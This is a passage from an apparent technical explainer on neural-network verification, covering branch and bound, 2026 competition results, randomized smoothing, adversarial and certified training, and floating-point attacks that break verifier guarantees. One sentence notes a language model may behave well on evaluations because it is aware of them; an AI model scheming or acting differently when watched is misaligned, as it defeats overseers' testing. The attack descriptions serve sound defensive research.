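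Every input falls into one of the two cases, and y is at least 0.5 in both, which proves the specification. The verifier did this without splitting B, but it had to recalculate B's range for each case, because the old range of −3 to 1 would have left the lower limit on y at 0 in both.

The method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound over the whole input set and stops if that proves the specification. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, usually by assuming that some undecided neuron is on in one half and off in the other. It then repeats the process on each half, discarding any case where the bound proves the specification. If every neuron in a case has been fixed as on or off, linear programming settles that case exactly. The number of on/off patterns is finite, so the method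 is complete, apart from rounding errors.

Completeness is impossible for software in general because, as Urban and Miné point out, no tool can automatically decide for every program whether it is correct. Such a tool does exist for ReLU networks, but it may have to examine exponentially many cases, as the problem's NP-completeness suggests. In practice, the bounds make it unnecessary to examine many of these cases. The small network's two undecided neurons allow up to four patterns, but checking two cases was enough.

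The number of cases depends on where the verifier splits. If it had split the small network at s = 1, where B switches on, even IBP would have succeeded. When s is below 1, B is 0 and A is at least 0. When s is above 1, A is at least 1 and B is at most 1. Both cases give a limit of 0.5. The verifier could instead split the input ranges. If it kept halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ until IBP succeeded on every piece, it would need six boxes. This works well when there are few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

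An older complete method gives the problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programming, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints z ≤ ua and z ≤ t − l(1 − a) replace the triangle's upper line. The output z must equal t when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation, and then branches on the switches.

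In practice, a complete solver may not finish in the time available. Gowal and colleagues gave such a solver ten minutes for each test image. If it ran out of time, they tried the linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable to attack. Their reported error rates may therefore be too high, which is safer than being too low.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

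The 2026 verification competition provides the best recent evidence of what these methods can do. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran every verifier on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with settings its developers had chosen. They grouped related instances into benchmarks, most of which had a total time limit of six hours or less. The best verifier on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received points in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

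The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language models.

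α,β-CROWN combines most of the methods above. It works backwards through the layers with straight lines, adjusts their slopes, and uses branch and bound when the resulting limits are too loose. (The "β" stands for multipliers that carry the assumptions of each case into the bounds.) It also runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at the same time.

SuperSimple uses PGD and the same kind of adjusted lines as α,β-CROWN but never splits, so comparing the two shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. The gap in proofs varied a lot between benchmarks. SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121 on networks that classify malware, compared with 54 and 139 on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

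Verification tools have also become much faster on those collision-avoidance networks. The first attempts to verify their 186 instances took from seconds to days per instance, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

### Why the size of a network says little

α,β-CROWN proved every instance on the largest network in the competition but did worse on two much smaller ones:

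| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

The number of undecided neurons matters more than the number of parameters. About three quarters of VGG-16's parameters belong to a single layer of 4,096 neurons, so they make the bounds slower to calculate but add at most 4,096 undecided neurons. The input set also affects how many neurons are undecided. Some of the VGG-16 instances let only one pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons decided, while others let all 150,528 input values change.

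The drone benchmark is at the other extreme. Its specifications cover whole regions of flight states rather than the neighbourhood of a single state, and its network contains both the controller and a model of how the drone moves. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 instances and found counterexamples for the other 12. No other verifier proved any of them, although the network has only 275 parameters.

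The type of computation also plays a part. The vision transformers multiply variable quantities together and divide by sums of exponentials, and straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. (ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The competition had little chance of exposing a false one, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every instance with a counterexample.)

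The overall figure of 94 per cent needs similar care, because the instances are not a random sample. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. It solved 91 per cent of the remaining instances.

Other benchmarks are harder than a random selection would be. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs with a hundred possible labels, leaves out every image that a basic version of CROWN could verify. SuperSimple, which relies on little more than basic CROWN, proved none of the 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Comparing the two verifiers on this benchmark therefore overstates how much splitting helps with typical images.

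Kaulen's benchmark shows how the selection of checks can change a verifier's success rate. α,β-CROWN had settled 95 per cent of his 60,000 checks. For the competition he picked 60 of them to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63 per cent. An engineer will learn more about whether a verifier can handle her network by trying it on a few of her own specifications than from either figure.

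### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large for these methods, developers can certify a different model. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after random noise is added to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

A small change to x shifts the cloud of noisy images only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f's votes can't change much. This leads to an exact guarantee. If f gives the winning label to noisy versions of x with probability at least p, and p is more than a half, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

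σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and f gives the same label to 1,000 noisy copies of an image. By the reasoning behind the 3/N bound, p is at least 0.993 at 99.9 per cent confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the certified distance is about 0.62.

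On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by two brightness levels gives a distance of 0.43, so the certificate covers it. On an image with 150,528 values, the same change gives a distance of 3.04, far outside the range the certificate covers. The sampling works for a network of any size or design because it only requires running f. For similar reasons, two entries in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer another sampling method, conformal prediction, which also gives only probabilistic guarantees.

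A smoothing certificate has a stated chance of being wrong, here one in a thousand, and it applies only to g. If a developer obtains the certificate but deploys f on its own, she has proved nothing about the deployed system. To use g, she has to run f many times for every image. f also has to be accurate on noisy images, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate on clean ones.

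## Training a model to meet a specification

A test or a proof can show a developer that her network violates its specification, but to remove the fault she has to change the network's weights. Because there are millions of them, the practical way is to retrain the network with the specification built into the loss function.

### Why ordinary training misses the specification

Ordinary training minimises the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 99 per cent costs 0.01, and a probability of 10 per cent costs 2.3. The optimisation procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

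the average of L(f_θ(x), y) over the training examples (x, y).

This formula does not include the specification. Suppose the training data for the lorry network give braking distances of 50, 60 and 70 metres for loads of 10, 20 and 30 tonnes, all at the same speed. A network that predicts these three distances exactly has a loss of zero, even if it predicts 55 metres for a load of 25 tonnes. That prediction violates monotonicity, because the network predicts a longer distance, 60 metres, for the lighter load of 20 tonnes. More examples would narrow the gaps between loads, but Kohli and colleagues warn that a model trained on plenty of data can still violate a desirable specification.

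Images leave far more room for this. Imagine a classifier with a single layer, whose margin (the score of the right label minus the score of a wrong one) is w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b. Changing every pixel value by up to ε can lower the margin by

ε × (|w₁| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and ε is two brightness levels, the margin drops by 2.4. The network therefore mislabels a neighbour of any photograph with a margin of 2, even though it labels the photograph itself correctly with 88 per cent confidence. The loss on the original photograph does not depend on the size of this drop.

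### Adversarial training

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues put the requirement into the formula by replacing each example with its worst variant. The weights should minimise

the average over (x, y) of the maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

where S(x) contains every image within ε of x. This is a min-max problem. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the developer's. For the single-layer classifier the inner maximum has an exact answer, because the worst variant lowers the margin by the amount above. For a deeper network, finding it is as hard as complete verification, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step attack from adversarial testing. Training then goes as follows:

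1. Take a batch of training images, for example 128 of them.
2. Run PGD on each image to find a variant with a high loss under the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the average loss on these variants.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the weights have changed.

With ten attack steps, each adjustment of the weights takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

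S(x) can also be built from similar sentences instead of similar images. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses networks that classify sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers generated misspelt and reworded versions of each sentence, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained those lists. During training, PGD searched the boxes for points that the network misclassified.

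This method can fail because the attack may miss the worst variant. Training then reduces only a lower bound on the maximum loss. The maximum itself may not fall, since the counterexamples may only have become harder for that attack to find.

N-FGSM saves computation by training on a single large attack step from a randomly altered image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares it with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. At the three smaller perturbation radii, N-FGSM's accuracy under attack came within about one percentage point of PGD training's. At the largest radius, the PGD-trained network classified 4.13 per cent of the images correctly and the N-FGSM-trained network classified none correctly. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting,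 in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but has almost no resistance to other attacks.

Multi-step training is more reliable, and the PGD-trained network in the 2018 studies withstood attacks that defeated most other defences. But *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can produce misleading gradients under some settings. Re-tests of more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack often showed that the reported robustness was over ten percentage points too high. A developer who has trained against one attack therefore needs to test with others, or obtain a proof. The same caution applies to training a language model not to scheme, since the model may behave well on evaluations partly because it is aware of them.

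### Training on a proven bound

Certified training computes an upper bound on the inner maximum, a value that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in S(x), and adjusts the weights to lower that bound.

Suppose the sloth classifier has only two labels, so that its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. The invented figures below show how the different losses relate:

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
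| Original photograph | 5.1 | 0.006 |
| Worst variant that PGD finds | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Worst variant that exists | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Lower limit on the margin from IBP | −2.0 | 2.13 |

For the photograph, ordinary training minimises the loss on the original image (0.006), adversarial training minimises the highest loss an attack finds among the allowed variants (0.26), and certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss across all of them (2.13). The developer cares about the true worst-case loss (0.37), which usually can't be calculated. If certified training makes the lower bound on the margin from interval bound propagation (IBP) positive, the photograph's label is proven for every allowed variant without a search.

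Gowal and colleagues made this work with interval bound propagation (IBP) in 2018. Their loss, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) set it out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, is

κ × (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) × (IBP's limit on the loss).

The procedure starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and a perturbation radius ε of zero. Over hundreds of passes through the training data, it lowers κ towards zero and raises ε to its full value.

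Starting at full strength would fail because an untrained network's intervals are so wide. Each layer multiplies the radius by the absolute values of its weights. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 5, seven layers can widen the interval by a factor of 5⁷, or 78,125. The upper bound on the loss is then enormous, and the quickest way to lower it is to shrink the weights until every image gets nearly the same scores, which narrows the intervals but makes the network useless. Starting with a tiny ε keeps the intervals manageable at first, so the network can learn to classify before it has to keep them narrow. Later researchers shortened the process with better starting weights and a penalty that keeps the bounds under control.

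### Why the loosest bounds train best

IBP has mostly trained better networks than tighter methods have, even though it gives the loosest bounds of the methods in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that IBP has been at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of the loosest bounds. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it needs a bound that changes gradually with them. Tighter methods often choose between lines to bound a neuron, and a small change in the weights can flip the choice. For example, one common rule gives the lower line of a ReLU neuron a slope of 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If the range moves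 from (−1.01, 1) to (−1, 1.01), the lower limit on the neuron's output jumps from 0 to −1, while IBP's lower limit stays at 0. The jump does little harm in verification, because a verifier can try several lines and keep the best result. During training, however, the gradient can indicate an improvement that the next step does not produce.

Training also removes much of IBP's disadvantage by changing the network that IBP has to bound. The small network from the account of bounding methods shows how. With s between −2 and 2, it computed

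y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) + 0.5,

and IBP could prove only that y is at least −0.5. Now consider

y = 1.5 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(s)).

This is the same function. It gives 0.5 when s is negative, rises with s, and stays at 1.5 once s passes 1. But the IBP bounds are now 0 to 2 for the inner ReLU, 0 to 1 for the outer one, and 0.5 to 1.5 for y, which is the exact range of y. A network with two layers of two neurons could compute either version, depending on its weights. Both versions have the same ordinary training loss because they give the same outputs, but the second has a lower IBP loss.

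Many sets of weights for a large network fit the training data about equally well, so training can favor those that give narrow intervals. Neurons that stay on or stay off throughout S(x) also help, because they add no error to the tighter methods and need no splitting. This is why networks trained with IBP are easier for other verifiers too. Adversarial training does not push the network toward either property. De Palma reports that verifiers, despite steady progress, fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

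One recent experiment seems to contradict him. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and tried to certify them on a sample of 512 images. At ε = 0.006, they certified 67 per cent of the images for the PGD-trained network and 1 per cent for the IBP-trained one. There are good reasons to discount this result. The IBP-trained network did no better than one with ordinary training, which suggests that the IBP training had not worked. The results on handwritten digits are also hard to believe. A proof for a large ε covers every smaller one, so certified accuracy should fall as ε grows, but for the IBP-trained digit network it rose from 18 per cent at 0.01 to 78 per cent at 0.08.

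### Mixing the attack and the bound

Pure IBP training gives networks that are easy to verify but not very accurate. The limit of 2.13 in the sloth example is far above the true worst case of 0.37, so much of the training goes toward preventing failures that cannot happen, which reduces accuracy.

More recent methods combine the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others introduced in 2024, minimises

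α × (IBP's limit on the loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image).

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. In the sloth example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.45, fairly close to the true worst case. With α = 0.01 the loss is 0.28, which is below the true worst case. The mixture is therefore no longer an upper bound, and a low value does not prove that the network meets the specification, even on the training images. Training on the mixture is meant to steer the weights towards a network that a stronger verifier can handle later.

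SABR, a related method from 2023, gives up soundness during training in a different way. It uses PGD to find a damaging variant and then runs IBP on a small box around that variant instead of on the whole of S(x). The intervals are much narrower, but the box leaves out most of the allowed images.

These methods depend on branch and bound to complete the verification. The published MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35 per cent with bounds alone and 63.24 per cent with a complete verifier. The network was already robust on the additional 12 per cent or so of test images, but bounds alone could not prove it.

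### Real weakness and unproven robustness

The best current evidence on certified networks comes from the 60,000 checks that Konstantin Kaulen ran for his benchmark in the 2026 competition. He had trained all six classifiers with MTL-IBP. The table covers the three that use CNN-7, the seven-layer network researchers usually use to compare certified training methods. TinyImageNet consists of slightly larger photographs divided into 200 classes.

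| Images and ε | Right on the original | Proven for every variant | Timed out | Right on the original, but a variant fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |

The last column is the standard accuracy minus the proofs and timeouts. This assumes the verifier timed out only on images the network labels correctly, which is reasonable because a mislabelled original image is already a counterexample.

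The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, and at most that figure plus the percentage of inputs on which the verifier timed out. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the range is 35.49 to 36.83 per cent. A perfect verifier could therefore raise the certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points, so nearly all of the shortfall is real weakness in the network.

Timeouts matter more for the wider version of the network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 60.28 per cent, but 14.33 per cent of the images are undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 per cent. The standard version's range, 66.04 to 72.62 per cent, falls within the wider version's. The standard version was certified on more images, but these results don't establish which version is more robust.

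Adversarially trained networks score much higher. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The highest empirical robust accuracy he lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28 per cent, from a network with a standard accuracy of 93.6 per cent. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different network of the same design first, and Bunzel's entries end in 2024, so the current record may differ.)

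The figures of 75.28 and 35.49 per cent belong to different networks, and the first is an upper limit while the second is a lower one, so the gap between them does not measure robustness that verifiers have yet to prove. Better verification could not raise CNN-7's figure from 35.49 to 75.28 per cent, because the verifier has already found failures for most of the images it has not proved robust.

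The adversarially trained network is probably the more robust of the two, but the evidence does not prove it. A better attack would have to lower its score by more than 38 points to bring it level with CNN-7, whereas 1,000 restarts lowered the score of the adversarially trained classifier that Marius Mosbach tested by less than five. A developer has to choose between the adversarially trained network's likely score of 75 per cent and CNN-7's certain score of 35 per cent.

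### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Both kinds of training make networks less accurate on unaltered inputs, and papers about defences often leave out how much. They usually report the defended network's accuracy on these inputs, but not what the same network would have scored after ordinary training.

For 184 of 186 adversarially trained models, Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on average, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. About half of these comparisons relied on a related architecture, because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Using only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 gap to 14 points and leaves the others nearly the same.

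Networks with certified training make more errors on ordinary images. At a radius of 8/255, CNN-7 misclassifies 43% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, while an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common and fairly small network, misclassifies 7%. The architectures differ, so not all of this gap comes from the training. But the radius clearly matters, since CNN-7's standard accuracy is 26 percentage points lower at 8/255 than at 2/255.

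Robustness alone cannot explain the whole drop in standard accuracy, since the leading adversarially trained network has 93.6 per cent standard accuracy and considerable resistance to attack at the same radius. Much of the drop seems to come from requiring that robustness be provable with today's methods. De Palma's latest proposal is to reduce the drop by training the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one. An extra term in the loss function penalises differences between the values in the last hidden layers of the two networks, and IBP bounds how large those differences can become within S(x). He reports significantly better combinations of standard and certified accuracy, with far more certified robustness than the adversarially trained network has.

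Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how often the system will receive the inputs that the specification protects against. If nobody attacks a photo classifier, the 36 extra mistakes per 100 photographs come with no benefit. If a controller's sensors are always noisy, every input is slightly altered, so accuracy on clean data is not the relevant measure.

### The dispute over comparisons

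Since a developer can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy by changing α or κ, it isn't obvious which training method is best. Most papers report one setting per method. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, tuned each method systematically, but only for certified accuracy. De Palma cites a recent study to support his claim that methods that mix attacks and bounds produce the best certified networks.

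Kaulen and colleagues object that a single setting can make almost any method look better or worse than it is, so they compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of results that cannot be improved on one measure without losing on the other. To find it, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each, varying all the important settings together, and used a complete verifier on the best networks. This improved the older methods' results a lot. The table shows standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN-IBP is a 2020 method that bounds the final output with straight lines and everything before it with IBP.

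| Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR (2023) | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

The newer methods still do better at this radius. At 8/255 the differences in certified accuracy almost disappear. Retuned IBP reached 35.35 per cent and retuned MTL-IBP 35.27, although MTL-IBP's standard accuracy was about three points higher. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and their results support this for certified accuracy. Their search may be biased, since it ranked candidates by what incomplete verifiers could prove and so may have missed networks that need branch and bound for verification.

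Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which defeats the purpose of a separate test set. They did the same in their main experiments to keep the comparison fair, then repeated the search for settings on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The results were almost always worse, and they conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. Kaulen does not say how he chose the settings for his competition networks, so the figures in the earlier table may be too high as well.

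Choosing the settings this way makes it less certain that CNN-7 will label every variant correctly for 66 per cent of new photographs, as estimated. But if the verifier has proved that CNN-7 does so for a particular photograph, the proof still holds.

### What training leaves to be done

Even in pure IBP training, whose loss is a true bound, the bounds calculated during training cover only the training images, so each new image needs its own proof with the final weights. For small controllers, developers can run a verifier inside the training loop and train on each counterexample it finds, but only the last verification run can certify the finished controller.

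Without the training, however, most of those proofs would be infeasible, as Huang and colleagues found when they ran IBP on text classifiers. Even on networks trained to be easier to verify, proofs still take a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of computation to verify the MTL-IBP networks on the Pareto front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged. They therefore recommend training networks that are quick to verify, instead of giving verifiers ever more time to complete proofs for a few more images.

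## What a proof about a network leaves open

A manufacturer who proves that a network meets its specification can conclude that the product containing it is safe only if four other things are true. The specification must cover the inputs the product will receive, and the network in the proof must behave like the program that runs in the product. The verifier must have worked correctly, and meeting the specification must amount to what people mean by "safe".

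The proof establishes none of these. If an engineer puts the chances that they are false at 5, 1, 1 and 10 per cent, she can be at least 83 per cent sure that all four hold. To become more confident, she has to examine them one by one.

### Whether the proof covers the right inputs

One of Goodfellow and Papernot's two objections to proofs of local robustness is that nobody can list all the points around which a classifier's answer should stay the same. That would require foreseeing every input that will occur naturally.

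The other objection is that the images that look like a given photograph form a larger and less regular set than the small boxes researchers use as neighbourhoods. Researchers use small boxes because people agree that every image in a small enough box shows the same thing. But the sloth photograph still shows a sloth when every pixel is brightened by ten levels, and the brightened image lies far outside a box with a radius of two levels. Enlarging the box helps only up to a point. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets every pixel value reach 0.5, so the boxes around all photographs contain the same flat grey image, and no network could be robust around both a sloth and a race car.

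Some researchers have answered this objection by changing the shape of the input set. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a benchmark based on the movements of a camera in a room. Its designers calculated how far each pixel value can change as the camera shifts or turns slightly, and used those limits as the input set. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six. The movements are tiny, though, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to produce slanted versions of each digit, and the specification limits the numbers that control the slant. Several verifiers settled all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs, but the proofs cover only the distortions the second network can produce.

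Certified accuracy is meant to deal with the objection about unlisted points, and it does so by sampling. Konstantin Kaulen's CNN-7 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each of the 6,604 proofs behind that figure is certain, but applying the figure to other photographs is a statistical inference with a standard error of

√(0.6604 × 0.3396 / 10,000) = 0.0047.

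At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.96 times this, or about 0.9 percentage points either way. That gives a range of 65.1 to 67.0 per cent, which applies only to photographs drawn from the same source as the test images. If users take their pictures at night, the proofs remain true, but the percentage may be very different.

A developer could instead run the verifier on each photograph as it arrives, without having to list the photographs in advance. If an attacker has altered the photograph by at most ε, and the verifier proves that the label stays the same everywhere within ε of the altered version, then the original would have received that label too. The label may still be wrong, because there is no correct label to check it against. The check also has to be fast, and Kaulen's limit of 1,000 seconds per image would be too long for a moving car.

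The best reply to Goodfellow and Papernot comes from control, where the input set can be every state the system can be in. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition has nine control tasks, with states of two to six numbers. In each task, a network acts as a safety certificate by marking some states as safe. The specification requires that every marked state respect the safety limits and that the controller lead from marked states only to marked states. If both requirements hold throughout the state space, a system that starts in a marked state never breaks a limit. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

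Such a proof has no sampling error because it uses no test set. But it relies on a model of how the system moves, which the designers built into the network being verified, and the engineer has to show separately that this model is accurate. The approach doesn't carry over easily to photographs. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values are noise with no right label, so someone would first have to define which images count as legitimate. Goodfellow and Papernot also raised the possibility that no model will ever be both fully robust and accurate, in which case no one could prove that a model is both.

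### Whether the proof describes the program that runs

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the program in the product uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, float32, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. This makes the order of operations matter:

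(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A network layer may add up thousands of products, and different machines may add them in different orders. Because of rounding, the order can affect the total, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs. The difference is usually far too small to change a label, but it can do so if a verifier has proved only that the right label scores very slightly higher than the others.

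Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point error. They searched a trained network for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed other networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that their search started from synthetic inputs, whereas its own attack found mislabelled images within the certified distance of unaltered test photographs.

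Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a better idea of how much rounding matters in practice. He tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has itself been formally verified, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin between two labels can change as the image changes. If the margin m satisfies

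m > L × ε,

no change of size ε can reduce it to zero. For example, if L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so a margin of 2 is enough. (As with randomized smoothing, distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.) The check takes milliseconds. Since L usually overstates how sensitive the network is, one might expect the slack to absorb any rounding.

Murray found counterexamples for all three networks he tried, but only at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far smaller than any change of practical interest. He found none at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3 and with pixel values restricted to the 256 levels of an image file.

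Murray then changed the weights as a malicious supplier might. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But near a million, the numbers float32 can represent are a sixteenth apart, so the subtraction removes the million and leaves the rounding errors. The gap between the exact and actual outputs grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that received a different label. He used the same method to refute 370 certificates on a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9 per cent, and a better search might refute more.

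Rounding seems to be a small risk for a developer who trained the network, and a larger one for a buyer who gets the weights from somebody else. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks to mislead verifiers by detecting features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They conclude that a verifier has to bound the outputs the deployed machine will produce, and argue that this takes much more computation than bounding the outputs of exact arithmetic.

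Murray calculates the largest effect that rounding could have anywhere within ε of the image, and requires the margin to exceed Lε by enough to cover it. The new check rejected every certificate he had refuted. It certified almost as many images as before, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. This is good evidence that the problem can be solved for fairly simple networks of this kind. The guarantee still depends on the deployed machine rounding each operation in the standard way.

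Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted a counterexample that met the constraints within a small tolerance. This loosened the property being checked, so one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the looser one, and both would count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within its limits, and they ran the network on one fixed set of software. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but the result did not count against a rival that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so a borderline case could come out differently elsewhere.

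Sometimes the verified network and the deployed one differ by much more than rounding. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work on the resulting networks. Designers also simplify networks to make them verifiable. One competition benchmark concerns database indexes that use a tree of networks, where the first network chooses which one runs next. Verifiers could not handle this choice, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree, and a proof about that network does not apply to the original tree.

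### Whether the verifier is correct

A verifier is usually a complicated program, and it can give incorrect results. Five of the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition had no incorrect results in the regular track, among them PyRAT and the runner-up, Vibecheck. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, SobolBox two, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These totals include both false proofs and claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples, so its total is a poor measure of false proofs.

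The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers count one only when another verifier finds a valid counterexample. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. ACT's 200 unrefuted proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 could also be unsound.

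Zhou and colleagues addressed the problem by building networks whose counterexamples they already knew. They trained 26 small networks to mislabel certain chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else, two aims that conflict. Each network had to mislabel the points by only a small margin, because a larger one made them easier for attacks to find. Each round of training also reused the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds, since otherwise the network kept losing its resistance to old attacks as it learned to resist new ones.

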